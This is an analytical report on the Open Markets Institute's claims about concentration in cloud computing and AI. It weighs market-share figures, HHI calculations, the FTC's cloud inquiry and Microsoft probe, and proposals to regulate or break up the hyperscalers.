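# The Open Markets Institute on concentration in cloud computing and AI chips

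## The Open Markets Institute and how it counts cloud market shares

The Open Markets Institute is a non-profit research and advocacy group that campaigns against monopoly from offices in Washington and Brussels. It began as a programme of New America, a Washington think tank, and became independent in 2017. Barry Lynn is its executive director. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), a paper on AI policy for the White House, describes the institute's mission as protecting the political economy from "concentrations of private power". Its newsletter covers airlines, banks and hospitals as well as technology companies.

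Much of the institute's writing on the cloud comes from people who study the news business. Courtney Radsch directs the Center for Journalism & Liberty, a programme within the institute, and Karina Montoya has worked there as a senior reporter. In *Market Concentration in Cloud Services and Its Impact on Investigative Journalism*, Radsch and Montoya (2024) pointed out that reporters who use AI tools to sift terabytes of leaked documents do so on rented machines, often from companies they also report on. Montoya wrote the institute's main report on AI, *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), with Lynn and Max von Thun. Claire Lavin and George Colville have also written on the cloud for the institute.

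### Cloud computing and its layers

Cloud computing means renting storage, processing power and software over the internet from a firm that runs the data centres. The customer pays for what it uses and can change the amount at short notice. *Competition in the Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (Koo and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD, sorts cloud services into three layers by how much of the work the provider takes over. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies bare servers and storage, and the customer installs and runs everything on them. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider adds tools for building and running applications, such as a database that the provider updates and backs up. With software as a service (SaaS), the provider supplies a finished application, such as an office suite on subscription. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three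 "hyperscalers", sell all three layers. Most software firms sell only SaaS, and some of the best known, such as Zoom and Slack, run their products on Amazon's infrastructure.

AI developers rent computing for the same reasons as other companies, but the reasons are stronger for them. Training a model takes a very large amount of computing for a limited time. Running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference, takes computing in many countries at once, in amounts that are hard to predict. A young company that built its own data centres would have to find the money before it had a product. The Open Markets Institute says most AI companies get computing for both purposes from the cloud, and infers that the owners of the machines can favour their own services, "pick winners" and steer what others build. The strength of that conclusion depends a good deal on how much of the cloud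 the three firms actually hold.

### Where "two-thirds" comes from

The institute has given the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google three times in two years. Montoya (2023), in *Generative AI Concerns Fuel Federal Trade Commission Scrutiny of Cloud Services*, put it at 65% of the worldwide market and named no source. Radsch and Montoya put it at 67% at the end of 2023, and at 73% of the "public" cloud, meaning services open to any customer rather than systems set up for one organisation. The White House submission of March 2025 gives it as "two-thirds". The 67% and "two-thirds" figures come from the market-research company Synergy Research Group. The 65% matches Synergy's shares for the first quarter of 2023, when Amazon had 32%, Microsoft 23% and Google 10%.

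Synergy counts what providers earn from infrastructure, platforms and hosted private cloud, which is a cloud that a provider runs for a single customer, but it leaves out software. The institute's two articles don't make this clear. Both describe infrastructure, platforms and software as layers of the cloud, with Microsoft's Office 365 as an example of software, and then give the three firms' combined share as a share of "cloud services". Radsch and Montoya also define the public cloud as including software. They cite a figure of $564 billion for worldwide cloud spending in 2023, whereas Synergy's market came to $68 billion in the third quarter of that year, or about $270 billion at an annual rate. So the three firms held about two-thirds of a market roughly half as large as the articles suggest.

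A change in Synergy's method causes a smaller problem. Synergy Research Group explained in a footnote to *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024) that it had moved some revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, out of infrastructure and platforms and into software. Microsoft's share dropped from 23% to 20% in a single quarter. The institute cited Synergy's *Cloud is a Global Market* (2024) for its "two-thirds". That report predates the change and gives the three firms 32%, 23% and 12%. By March 2025 the newer figures, which add up to 64%, were four months old. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives the three firms a combined 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% a year after that.

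"Two-thirds" is about right for the public cloud alone, where the three companies held 67% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). The trade publication CRN also mixes up the two measures. Its *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives 67% as the three companies' share of all infrastructure spending, but the individual shares it lists add up to 63%.

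*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported Synergy's shares for the third quarter of 2026 as 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, 61% in all. Amazon had lost three points in a year and Google had gained three. Radsch and Montoya wrote in 2024 that the market was becoming more concentrated. Synergy's revised numbers support this until 2025, with concentration rising by about a point a year, but it has fallen since. The three firms' combined quarterly revenue still rose over the year, from about $67 billion to about $102 billion, because the whole market grew by 55% to $168 billion a quarter.

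### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

A combined share is a crude measure, because 61% could mean three firms of similar size or one large firm and two small ones. Competition authorities prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, three equal firms score 3,333 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The calculation below uses the shares that Haranas reported.

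| Provider | Share (%) | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle and Alibaba | 4 each | 32 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2 each | 12 |
| Twelve others | about 1 each | 12 |
| Sum | about 90 | 1,358 |

The remaining tenth of the market belongs to firms with less than 1% each, which can add ten points at most. The index is therefore about 1,360, give or take 60 points because Synergy rounds the market shares. The three hyperscalers account for 1,293 of those points.

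The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publish thresholds for the index in their merger guidelines. Under the 2010 version, a market between 1,500 and 2,500 was moderately concentrated and one above 2,500 was highly concentrated. The 2023 version lowered the threshold for "highly concentrated" to 1,800. The cloud market as Synergy measures it is below that, and the agencies would have called it unconcentrated under the 2010 guidelines. This is a problem for the institute, but a smaller one than it appears, because the thresholds are meant for screening mergers, not for testing whether firms that grew mostly by building data centres have power over their customers. Under the 2023 guidelines, for example, the agencies presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points in a market already above 1,800.

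One of the institute's critics, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), had already made this calculation in 2023. ICLE, a research centre that urged the FTC to be cautious about intervening in the cloud, used Synergy's shares for the first quarter of that year: 32%, 23%, 10%, 4% and 3%. Their squares add up to 1,678. If 28 firms with 1% each made up the rest of the market, the index was 1,706. If a single firm held the rest, it was 2,462, which ICLE itself called a large overestimate. Both results were "moderately concentrated" under the guidelines then in force. The lower, more realistic result would also be "moderately concentrated" under the stricter guidelines issued that December.

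Competition doesn't explain all of the fall from 1,706 in 2023 to about 1,360 now. Between the second and third quarters of 2024, the sum of the big three's squared market shares fell from 1,697 to 1,530. Microsoft, whose revenue Synergy had just reclassified, accounted for 129 of those 167 points. Amazon's loss of market share has contributed most to the fall since then.

ICLE also described its numbers as shares of infrastructure, but Synergy's count includes platforms and hosted private cloud too. Gartner (2025), another market-research company, counts only infrastructure, meaning bare servers and storage. For 2024 it gave Amazon 37.7%, Microsoft 23.9%, Google 9.0%, Alibaba 7.2% and Huawei 4.1%. The squares of those five shares alone add up to about 2,140, which is above the 1,800 line for a highly concentrated market. Adding platforms to the count puts the industry comfortably below that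 line.

Gartner is also the source of ICLE's best-known statistic, that Amazon's share of cloud infrastructure fell from 45% in 2019 to 39% in 2021. The share has fallen much more slowly since, to 39.0% in 2023 and 37.7% in 2024. In 2024 Microsoft and Google together gained slightly more than Amazon lost, raising the three companies' combined share from 70.2% to 70.6%. The figures support ICLE's view that Amazon has rivals able to take business from it, but the other side can point out that the infrastructure business Amazon lost in 2024 stayed, on balance, among the same three companies.

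### Which market?

ICLE's more basic objection is that none of these percentages is a share of a market in the sense antitrust law requires. A company that dislikes cloud prices can run its own servers. Dropbox, for example, left Amazon's cloud and built its own infrastructure, and Netflix uses Amazon for some work and its own delivery network for the rest. In ICLE's view, the cloud therefore competes with other information technology. The cloud made up only 7% or 12% of all spending on information technology, depending on the estimate.

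If companies' own servers belong in the same market and are about as large as the cloud, each hyperscaler's share halves, its square falls to a quarter, and the three firms' 1,293 points become 323. The assumption about size is plausible. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who put the cloud at 36% of all computing workloads in 2025, equal to the share on companies' own premises. But that estimate is also evidence against the view that the cloud is only a small part of the whole, as is one that Koo and Hogg cite from the research firm IDC, which put the cloud at around 30% of IT spending in 2022 and expected 47% by 2027.

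To draw the boundary of a market, authorities usually ask whether a single firm that controlled every cloud could profitably raise prices by a small amount, often 5%, or would lose too many customers. Dropbox could leave because it had about $2 billion in annual revenue and the engineers to do the job. Koo and Hogg describe newer businesses that exist only because the cloud spared them the cost of starting with their own machines, and these businesses can't credibly threaten to leave. ICLE's wide market therefore probably fits large, established companies but fits start-ups badly, which is a reason to distrust any single market share figure that covers both.

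Synergy's shares, however, are worldwide, and China is largely a separate market with its own leaders. Without Alibaba and the six other Chinese providers on Synergy's latest list, the three hyperscalers' share rises to about 68%, and the index is roughly 1,650. This calculation is rough because Alibaba also sells abroad and the rounding errors add up, but it better reflects the choice facing a customer in Ohio or Lyon. Koo and Hogg report that Amazon and Microsoft alone have up to 80% of the market in some of the largest OECD economies.

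### Power at a moderate share

American courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of a market, and no hyperscaler comes near that on either Synergy's or Gartner's count. The "two-thirds" is the combined share of three companies that compete with one another. Radsch and Montoya answer that a provider can use fees for moving data out, discounts for committed spending and similar practices to lock in customers who would rather leave.

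Suppose a company would have to spend $3 million on engineers, fees and retraining to change providers. A rival would have to offer savings of more than $3 million to make the move worthwhile, so the current provider can charge up to that much more than the rival without losing the account. This is true whatever the provider's market share. The argument therefore works against a firm with 26%, but this also weakens it as a defence of the institute's figure, because a provider with 2% could do the same to its own customers. Concentration matters before customers sign, when those who foresee the cost of switching can bargain for better terms. They bargain better when more than three large providers want their business.

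ICLE doubts that the trap is very strong, citing a survey in which 70% of companies using the cloud had more than one provider. Montoya, reporting on a 2023 FTC panel, heard that the cost of transferring data leads most companies to stay with one. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a company can keep its archive with Google and its website with Amazon and still be unable to move either. ICLE concedes that switching gets harder as customers move from basic storage and computing to more specialised services such as databases.

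Prices are more direct evidence than market shares, and they give ICLE a good case for the early years. Amazon charged 14 cents a month to store a gigabyte in late 2010 and 2.3 cents in May 2023. Cheaper hardware would explain some of that drop under any market structure, but the timing is stronger evidence. In a study that ICLE cites, the economists Byrne, Corrado and Sichel found that Amazon's storage prices fell by about 12% a year up to 2013 and about 25% a year from 2014 to 2016, after Microsoft began to post its own prices online. The evidence for later years is less clear. By one industry estimate, Amazon's average price for on-demand computing rose 23% in 2022, while Microsoft's fell 9%. ICLE distrusts the estimate's method and notes that Amazon was still cheaper.

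Overall cloud market share is only a proxy for the institute's claim about AI, because it combines the training of models with the hosting of shops, payrolls and archives. Gartner described AI as still a relatively small share of infrastructure revenue in 2024, but in mid-2026 Synergy put the growth of cloud services specific to generative AI at 165% a year. Some of the money goes to newcomers such as CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. The newcomers' shares are also hard to interpret, since Anthropic, an AI developer that Synergy now lists as a cloud provider with 2% of the market, is both a small rival to Amazon and Google and a large customer of theirs.

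## The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 cloud inquiry

On 22 March 2023 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission asked the public how cloud providers do business and whether their practices harm competition or security. Responses were voluntary, and the staff did not accuse any company of wrongdoing. Ten of the 20 questions in the *Solicitation for Public Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* (docket FTC-2023-0028) are about market power, including whether customers can negotiate their contracts and what it costs them to move their data to a rival. The other ten are about security. Comments were first due on 22 May, but the commission extended the deadline to 21 June.

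The Open Markets Institute appears not to have filed a comment of its own, since its March 2025 list of past submissions doesn't mention one. But Montoya covered the inquiry in the institute's newsletter of 25 May 2023, and Radsch and Montoya discussed it again in their March 2024 article in the *TechREG Chronicle*.

Montoya discussed an online panel that the commission held on 11 May. Lina Khan, then its chair, opened by asking why so few companies could provide such important infrastructure, according to the FTC (2023) transcript. Five outside experts then spoke about the industry, competition, open-source software, security and AI. Some had relevant interests. Salil Deshpande, a venture capitalist, had invested both in companies that the big cloud providers help and in companies that they hurt. Frédéric Jenny, an economist and former vice chair of the French competition authority, drew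 on a study commissioned by CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers.

The experts disagreed more than Montoya's account suggests. Abby Kearns, a technology executive, pointed out that IBM and Verizon had spent billions on their own clouds and that customers had chosen other providers. Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School saw both risks and benefits for security in concentration. When Amazon's cloud failed, Netflix and many other services went down, but a large provider can also repair a flaw for all its customers at once.

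### Committed-spend discounts

Large customers often promise to spend a minimum sum with one provider in return for lower prices. As Radsch and Montoya explain, customers find it hard to predict how much computing they will need, so many promise too much and spend the surplus on more services from the same provider. Suppose a company commits $1 million for the year and has used only $850,000 by December. It has to pay the remaining $150,000 anyway, so a rival selling a better database has to compete with one from the provider that is in effect free.

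Deshpande also complained that Amazon's discount programme puts independent software companies at a disadvantage. Customers who commit, say, $1 million get a discount on Amazon's own products, but only half that discount, up to a limit, on other companies' software bought through Amazon's marketplace. If Amazon takes 10% off its own database and 5% off an independent one, two products with a list price of $100,000 cost $90,000 and $95,000, a gap that a clearly better product could overcome. Montoya misreported the half discount as a discount of up to 50% on other companies' products, which would greatly help those companies, and the 2024 article repeats the mistake.

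These discounts also lower customers' bills. A customer whose contract is about to end can ask every provider to bid for the next one, so the discounts discourage switching most among customers who are in the middle of a contract or whose needs are too varied to move everything at once.

### Egress fees

Montoya put the charge for moving data out of the three big clouds at 5 to 20 cents per gigabyte. At those rates, moving 100 terabytes costs $5,000 to $20,000. Whether that deters a customer from switching depends on what else the customer is buying. For an AI developer about to spend $1 million on computing, the fee is 0.5% to 2% of the budget, so switching to a rival that is 3% cheaper would still save money.

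The calculation is different for an archive. At Amazon's 2023 price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, storing the same 100 terabytes costs $2,300 a month. A rival that charged 20% less would save the customer $460 a month, so recovering the fee would take between 11 and 43 months. A newsroom with a large store of leaked documents is closer to the archive case.

The fee matters more to customers who want to use two clouds at once. Radsch and Montoya give the example of a business that keeps its data in one cloud but prefers a rival's analytics service. If it sent 100 terabytes to the rival every month, it would pay $60,000 to $240,000 a year in egress fees, compared with $27,600 for storage. They also cite Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that the hyperscalers' fees can be five to ten times those of smaller competitors. That suggests the fees are well above cost, as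 Nagle also suspected.

In early 2024 Google, and then Amazon and Microsoft, announced that they would waive egress fees for customers who were leaving altogether. They continued to charge customers who stayed and regularly sent data elsewhere, which is the larger problem.

Montoya reported that transfer costs keep most companies with one provider, but no panellist in the FTC transcript says so. Nagle cited a 2022 survey in which 80% of companies used Amazon's cloud and 80% used Microsoft's, so at least 60% used both. Deshpande made the narrower point that once a company has most of its data in one cloud, the cost of taking it out is a reason to run new applications there too, an effect engineers call data gravity.

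### Bundles and software licences

Jenny explained to the panel that a provider with one strong product might tie it to another that faces real competition, to win customers for the second. The institute's main example is Teams, the chat and video application that Microsoft sold together with Office 365. An Office customer already has Teams, so Zoom or Slack must persuade that customer to pay for something similar. This could plausibly harm Zoom and Slack, but it doesn't tie anyone to Microsoft's data centres, because a company can use Office and Teams and still run its own software on Amazon's servers.

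Jenny's example is more relevant to the cloud. In 2019, he said, Microsoft began to require customers to buy their Office licences again if they stored their data on another company's cloud. Suppose a company's licences cost $200,000 and it can use them on Azure at no extra charge. To win the business, Amazon would have to charge $200,000 less than Azure for equally good servers. Jenny's evidence came from interviews with customers for the CISPE study, in which Microsoft's competitors had an interest. Radsch and Montoya don't include licences in their list of practices, but the commission has since paid more attention to licences than to anything on that list.

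Jenny was also cautious about remedies. Competition authorities had once made Microsoft offer a version of its software without a media player, and nobody wanted it. He thought economists still lacked a good way to tell bundles that customers like from bundles that mainly keep rivals out.

### Copying open-source software

Many software companies publish their code for anyone to use and earn money from support or a fuller paid version. Deshpande said that Amazon intercepts this income in several ways. It sells other companies' open-source programs as a service on its own cloud without paying them. It copied a project run by the company Elastic and developed the copy separately. It also built its own product that accepts the commands other programs use to communicate with MongoDB's database. Montoya, citing CNBC, wrote that Amazon had admitted using an older version of MongoDB's code to design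 the new service in 2019, and MongoDB's shares fell.

This does not obviously lock customers in. If two databases accept the same commands, customers can switch from MongoDB to Amazon without rewriting much of their software, and they should be able to switch back. Independent databases like MongoDB run on several clouds, which makes it easier for their users to move between clouds. The longer-term danger is that there may be fewer of these databases if Amazon takes the income that pays for their development.

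Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, objected that some open-source licences explicitly allow commercial use. Deshpande agreed that Amazon had done nothing illegal and said it was up to developers to write better licences. He now advises the companies he invests in to avoid permissive licences. That protects their income but results in less open-source software, which he regards as a loss for innovation.

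### From control of the cloud to control of AI

Radsch and Montoya's article relies on the institute's November 2023 report, *AI in the Public Interest*, to extend its argument from cloud computing to AI. They write that start-ups depend on rented computing, which lets the hyperscalers dictate contract terms, and that many start-ups also take money from the hyperscalers or work in partnership with them. The hyperscalers thus gain influence over the direction of AI, while demand for AI expands their clouds further.

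Weber described to the panel in more detail how this could happen. He recalled an estimate that AI start-ups spend about 80% of the capital they raise on computing. When a cloud provider invests in such a company, it may pay partly in cloud credits, which the company can spend only with that provider. The company's engineers then adapt its models to the provider's chips and software. By the time the credits run out, moving to another cloud, even a cheaper one, means redoing much of that work.

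In January 2025 the FTC (2025) published a separate staff report on partnerships between AI developers and the three largest cloud providers, covering Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the deals Amazon and Google each made with Anthropic. The staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud. The investors also gained shares of revenue and certain consultation or exclusivity rights. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the investors sensitive information about the developers.

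This is good evidence for the first half of the institute's argument, that the money creates dependence. There is less evidence for the second half, that cloud owners then decide what kind of AI others build. Anthropic had two of the three hyperscalers as investors, which gave it an alternative if either became too demanding. Microsoft also came to depend on OpenAI. When the commission later questioned Microsoft, it was concerned that the company had cancelled some of its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI and had come to rely on OpenAI's software. If so, the public may have lost a competitor in AI, a real harm, but a different one from cloud owners dictating what AI developers build.

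A company can also use its AI models to win cloud customers. Montoya noted, for example, that Google planned to sell access to its Pathways Language Model, one of its most powerful at the time, only to customers of its cloud.

### Allies, trade groups and rivals

Other critics did file comments. Vipra and Myers West (2023) wrote *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. They argued, like the Open Markets Institute, that concentration in the cloud was contributing to concentration in AI. They added that the providers could collect vast amounts of data and use it to strengthen their position, and that remedies would have to address every layer of computing. Some of the Open Markets Institute's work did reach the commission through another campaign group, Accountable Tech, which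 cited the institute's 2022 article about Amazon's "cloud monopoly". The article used that term although Amazon had only about a third of the market.

The industry's defenders mostly disputed that there was a separate cloud market. Like ICLE, NetChoice (2023), a lobbying group whose members include Amazon and Google, told the commission that the cloud was just one way for customers to meet their IT needs. CCIA (2023), a technology trade association, said the cloud had increased choice and reduced costs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called the sector "flush with competition" and saw no new role for the commission in how companies store, use or secure data.

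Axios (2023) wrote that the large technology companies "had their knives out" for one another. Google complained about Microsoft, according to a Reuters story in Inquirer Business, *Tech companies including Google gripe about unfair cloud practices* (2023). It objected mainly to the licensing terms that Jenny had described. Google had an obvious interest in the matter, but its complaint depended on how badly businesses need Windows and Office, not on whether the cloud was a concentrated market. NetChoice could therefore deny in 2023 that the cloud was a distinct market and still attack Microsoft's licences in 2024, when it called the consequences of the company's licensing decisions "extraordinary", according to GDN Online's *Microsoft faces wide ranging US antitrust probe*.

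### The commission's summary and the Microsoft investigation

The commission received 102 comments. Most dealt with competition, according to a November 2023 staff summary, and the most frequent complaints were about software licences, egress fees and minimum-spend contracts. Some commenters also worried that cloud credits would lock in AI companies. Radsch and Montoya wrote that regulators in the United States, Britain and France had "found common patterns of behavior" that showed the hyperscalers' power. This goes too far for the United States, where FTC staff reported what commenters had argued and ended by asking whether there were signs that cloud markets were less than fully competitive.

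Microsoft is the only company whose cloud business the commission has publicly been reported to be investigating since then. The commission is also suing Amazon, but over its online shop. In November 2024, Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* reported that the staff had drawn up a detailed demand for information after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners. Unlike the questions of March 2023, this was a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had received the demand and called it "broad, wide ranging".

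The investigation continued under Andrew Ferguson, whom Donald Trump made chair in January 2025. Staff kept meeting companies and collecting evidence, according to Fortune (2025). The FTC demanded records going back to 2016, including those on the cost of training AI models and Microsoft's trouble finding enough computing power for its customers. Most of the questions were about licences, and about a third were about AI.

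In early 2026 the commission sent at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors demands for evidence that Microsoft makes Windows, Office and other products harder to use on rival clouds, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It also asked about the AI, security and identity software that Microsoft builds into Windows and Office. Microsoft has said that some products work less well on other clouds because the underlying technology differs. It has relaxed some of its terms, mainly for smaller European providers. It has also been under pressure to build better security into its main products after a series of damaging hacks.

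The focus on licences has a legal advantage. If the commission can show that Microsoft has a monopoly in business software and uses it to win cloud customers, it may not need to prove a monopoly in the cloud, which would be hard given the hyperscalers' market shares. But winning on those grounds would do little about egress fees or committed-spend discounts, and nothing about Amazon's or Google's market share.

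Customers are still complaining. Woollacott (2026), in *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties*, reported a survey in October in which American technology leaders said they chose Azure mainly to avoid fees, and called on regulators to act. The survey records buyers' stated reasons but does not measure how many would leave if the fees disappeared. By early December 2026 the commission had not announced a complaint against Microsoft, a settlement or an end to the investigation.

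## The proposal to regulate the cloud as a utility and split it from its owners

The Open Markets Institute wants cloud providers to be regulated like electricity companies and separated from companies that also sell software, advertising or AI. It set out the plan in May 2025 in *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, a report by von Thun, who directs the institute's European work, and Lavin. Even a complete defeat for Microsoft over its licences would change less, because it would leave Amazon, Microsoft and Google in control of their clouds.

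Parts of the plan date back to late 2021, when the institute and a group of labour and justice organisations asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of American financial regulators, to put Amazon's cloud under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. In a statement that Common Dreams (2021) published after an Amazon outage that December, the institute argued that financial companies were handing essential work to an unregulated provider.

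### Equal terms for every customer

Under the plan, a dedicated regulator would audit cloud providers and stress-test their systems to prevent failures that spread to hospitals and banks. To prevent lock-in, it would require providers to connect their services to those of rivals and let customers take their data with them when they switch. Providers would also have to serve everyone on fair, public and equal terms. A provider could not, for example, keep scarce AI chips for its own models while a rival developer waited.

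The institute gave more detail on prices in July 2025 in *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a submission to the European Commission on a planned law of that name. Providers would publish their prices, show that they were proportionate to costs, and offer them to everyone. They could not tailor discounts or credits to individual customers. In *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, Teachout (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, describes this part of the plan as rate regulation and supports it.

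Railways are a common precedent. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) compares the discounts that large cloud customers get with the secret rebates of up to 50% that American railways gave big companies such as Standard Oil. Farmers paid the full price until regulation made rates more transparent. Nie, who has worked with the institute, and her co-authors also point out that computing power is easy to meter. The comparison works well for basic servers and storage, but less well for databases and AI tools, which differ from one provider to the next and have no standard unit.

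Basing prices on costs is also harder for chips than for railway track. If an AI chip costs $30,000, a provider that spreads this over six years records a cost of $5,000 a year, and one that spreads it over three years records $10,000. Nobody knows for certain how long a chip will be worth running, so the regulator would have to guess, and its guess could double a large part of the price. A cap on returns could also discourage providers from building before customers have signed up. Utility regulators often deal with this by guaranteeing a return on investments they approve, but then customers pay for the investments that turn out to be mistakes.

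A rule requiring equal prices would probably make providers less willing to match a rival's offer. Suppose a provider has a hundred customers who each pay $1 million a year, and a rival offers one of them a price 10% lower. Today the provider can match the offer for $100,000 a year. If it had to give every customer the same price, matching would cost $10 million, so it would probably let the customer go. That would help the rival, as the institute intends, but customers who don't want to move would lose their best argument for a discount. Published prices would also make it easier for the three large providers to follow one another's increases. ICLE's figures show that storage prices fell much faster once Microsoft was competing openly with Amazon, which is a reason to be careful about replacing competition with price rules where competition works.

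### Where to cut

Von Thun and Lavin would also make Amazon, Microsoft and Google spin off their clouds as independent companies. A cloud provider could then no longer favour its owner's other products, and the owner could no longer use products such as Windows to push customers into its cloud.

The case for a split is strongest for Microsoft's licences. If Microsoft didn't own Azure, it would have no reason to charge more for Office on Amazon's servers, because it would have no cloud business to protect. A rule on licences would leave Microsoft with an incentive to charge more, and someone would have to enforce the rule.

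In its July 2025 submission, the institute also said that separation would reduce market concentration, end cross-subsidies and resolve geopolitical concerns. The claim about concentration is wrong, at least for the cloud itself, because Amazon's cloud would still have its 26% of the market the day after it left Amazon. Separation would also do little for a European government worried about the US government unless Amazon's European data centres went to European buyers, because an independent Amazon cloud would still be an American company.

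Separation would end cross-subsidies, but they have also produced competition. Google's cloud lost money for years and reported its first quarterly operating profit only in 2023, so the rest of Google had to pay for its growth. Google's cloud has since gained market share, while Amazon has lost some. If the institute's rule had applied ten years ago, customers might now have two large providers instead of three.

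The effect of a split also depends on what counts as the cloud. The institute would have the three companies divest "the bulk" of their cloud operations. If Amazon's databases went with its data centres, the new company would still host MongoDB while competing with it. Vanderbilt University's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) cites von Thun and Lavin's report. *After the AI Crash* (2026), also from Vanderbilt, proposes separating algorithms from data centres instead. It calls this a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks. This would deal more directly with the worry that cloud owners favour their own AI models. It would also break up teams that now design models, chips and data centres together, and lose some of the efficiency of that work.

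The telecoms analyst Roslyn Layton, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, objects that smaller firms have less capital to invest in technology and that breaking up Amazon's cloud would take years. Layton works for a consultancy to the mobile industry and wants cloud companies to help pay for broadband networks. The objection about capital applies to cutting Amazon's cloud into pieces, but the institute would separate it from Amazon whole. The objection about time is harder to answer. Layton notes that an American court found that Google's search business was a monopoly but declined to break it up. Verdi (2026) reported in *The Corner Newsletter*, the institute's own publication, that a second judge has since refused to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange. In both cases the government had already won on the question of monopoly, which no authority has done over cloud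 computing in an American court.

The institute has since allowed for a milder version. In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, a policy brief that was online by April 2026, von Thun and Colville ask the EU to move towards "full ownership (or functional) separation". Under functional separation, Amazon would keep its cloud but run it at arm's length, as BT had to with Openreach, which runs most of Britain's telephone network. This is cheaper and easier to reverse than a full split, but the parent company still gains whenever the cloud business favours it, so a regulator has to keep watching. EU law already requires some unbundling in energy and telecommunications, but not in the cloud, according to Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026).

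### Public computing and public contracts

Von Thun and Lavin's remaining proposal is for governments to move contracts away from the three hyperscalers and pay for some "public compute", which would hold sensitive public data and serve researchers, non-profits and start-ups that the market serves badly. The state would not try to replace private providers. This proposal is the only part of the plan that directly adds suppliers, and a government can begin it without a court case or a new regulator.

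*Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that national clouds raise costs and slow growth without providing better technical security. That is a good reason not to move everything to one, but a weaker objection to moving police or health records, where a government may accept higher costs in return for control. *After the AI Crash* suggests building a public cloud more cheaply, from data centres left stranded if the AI boom collapses.

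### Outages

The institute often cites the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. In an invitation to a webinar on its report, the institute put the damage at more than $5 billion and wrote that the outage underscored the danger of "highly concentrated" technology.

However, CrowdStrike does not belong to any of the hyperscalers, and its update crashed customers' own machines as well as rented ones. A company that used Windows and CrowdStrike would have suffered just as much even if it had never rented a server. Von Thun's statement that day, *Regulate & Diversify Tech Gatekeepers to Prevent Widespread Outages*, was more careful and attributed the failure to concentration in operating systems, cloud computing and security software together. The failure provides good evidence about concentration in operating systems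 and security software, but very little about the cloud.

Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 is a much better example. It began with a minor update to the system that translates internet names into addresses, lasted 13 hours and disrupted more than 2,000 businesses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Analyst* (2025). Layton adds that the British tax authority also went down. She cites an estimate of $75 million in losses per hour, or about $1 billion over the whole outage. She also says total losses may reach tens of billions, which would require a far higher hourly rate.

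Small providers also fail, so the outage alone doesn't prove that concentration is harmful. If every provider fails for 13 hours a year, a hospital loses 13 hours whichever one it uses. But if all ten hospitals in a city use the same provider, they fail together and ambulances have nowhere to go. If each used a different provider, nine would probably stay open when one failed. Concentration therefore makes a failure more damaging, even if large providers fail less often. Stress tests and compulsory backups would help with this, but divestment would not, because an independent Amazon cloud would have the same customers in the same data centres.

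### Cut-offs

After Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with them, saying Parler could not effectively remove posts that encouraged violence. Nie and colleagues count this as censorship by a private company. Parler was back online with a smaller host about a month later, but a month is a long time for a social network to be offline.

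The institute's rules would forbid a provider to cut customers off "arbitrarily", but they might not have protected Parler, because Amazon gave a reason for cutting it off. A regulator would have had to decide whether that reason was good enough, which would give a public body some of the power over speech that Amazon has now. Supporters of the plan would answer that a public body has to explain its decisions and that customers can appeal them.

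Nie and colleagues also mention Signal, an encrypted messaging app that evaded censors in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates by disguising its messages as traffic to other services on the same cloud. Google and Amazon stopped this. The method had worked only because those governments could not block Signal without also blocking a large part of the internet. They could have blocked a small cloud provider with little disruption, so in this case concentration had at first protected users.

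The institute's main example of foreign pressure is Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Its submission says that Microsoft cancelled Khan's access to its Office services, including email, in May 2025, after the Trump administration imposed sanctions. Microsoft has said that it never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Both accounts can be true, and one official's loss of email is serious. But the case shows the reach of American law more than the effect of market share, since an American email company with 1% of the market would have had to comply with the same sanctions. The same is true of the Cloud Act, which, von Thun writes in *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, makes American providers hand over data even if they store it abroad. Europeans who fear a cut-off need providers outside American control, and breaking up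 the American ones would not create any.

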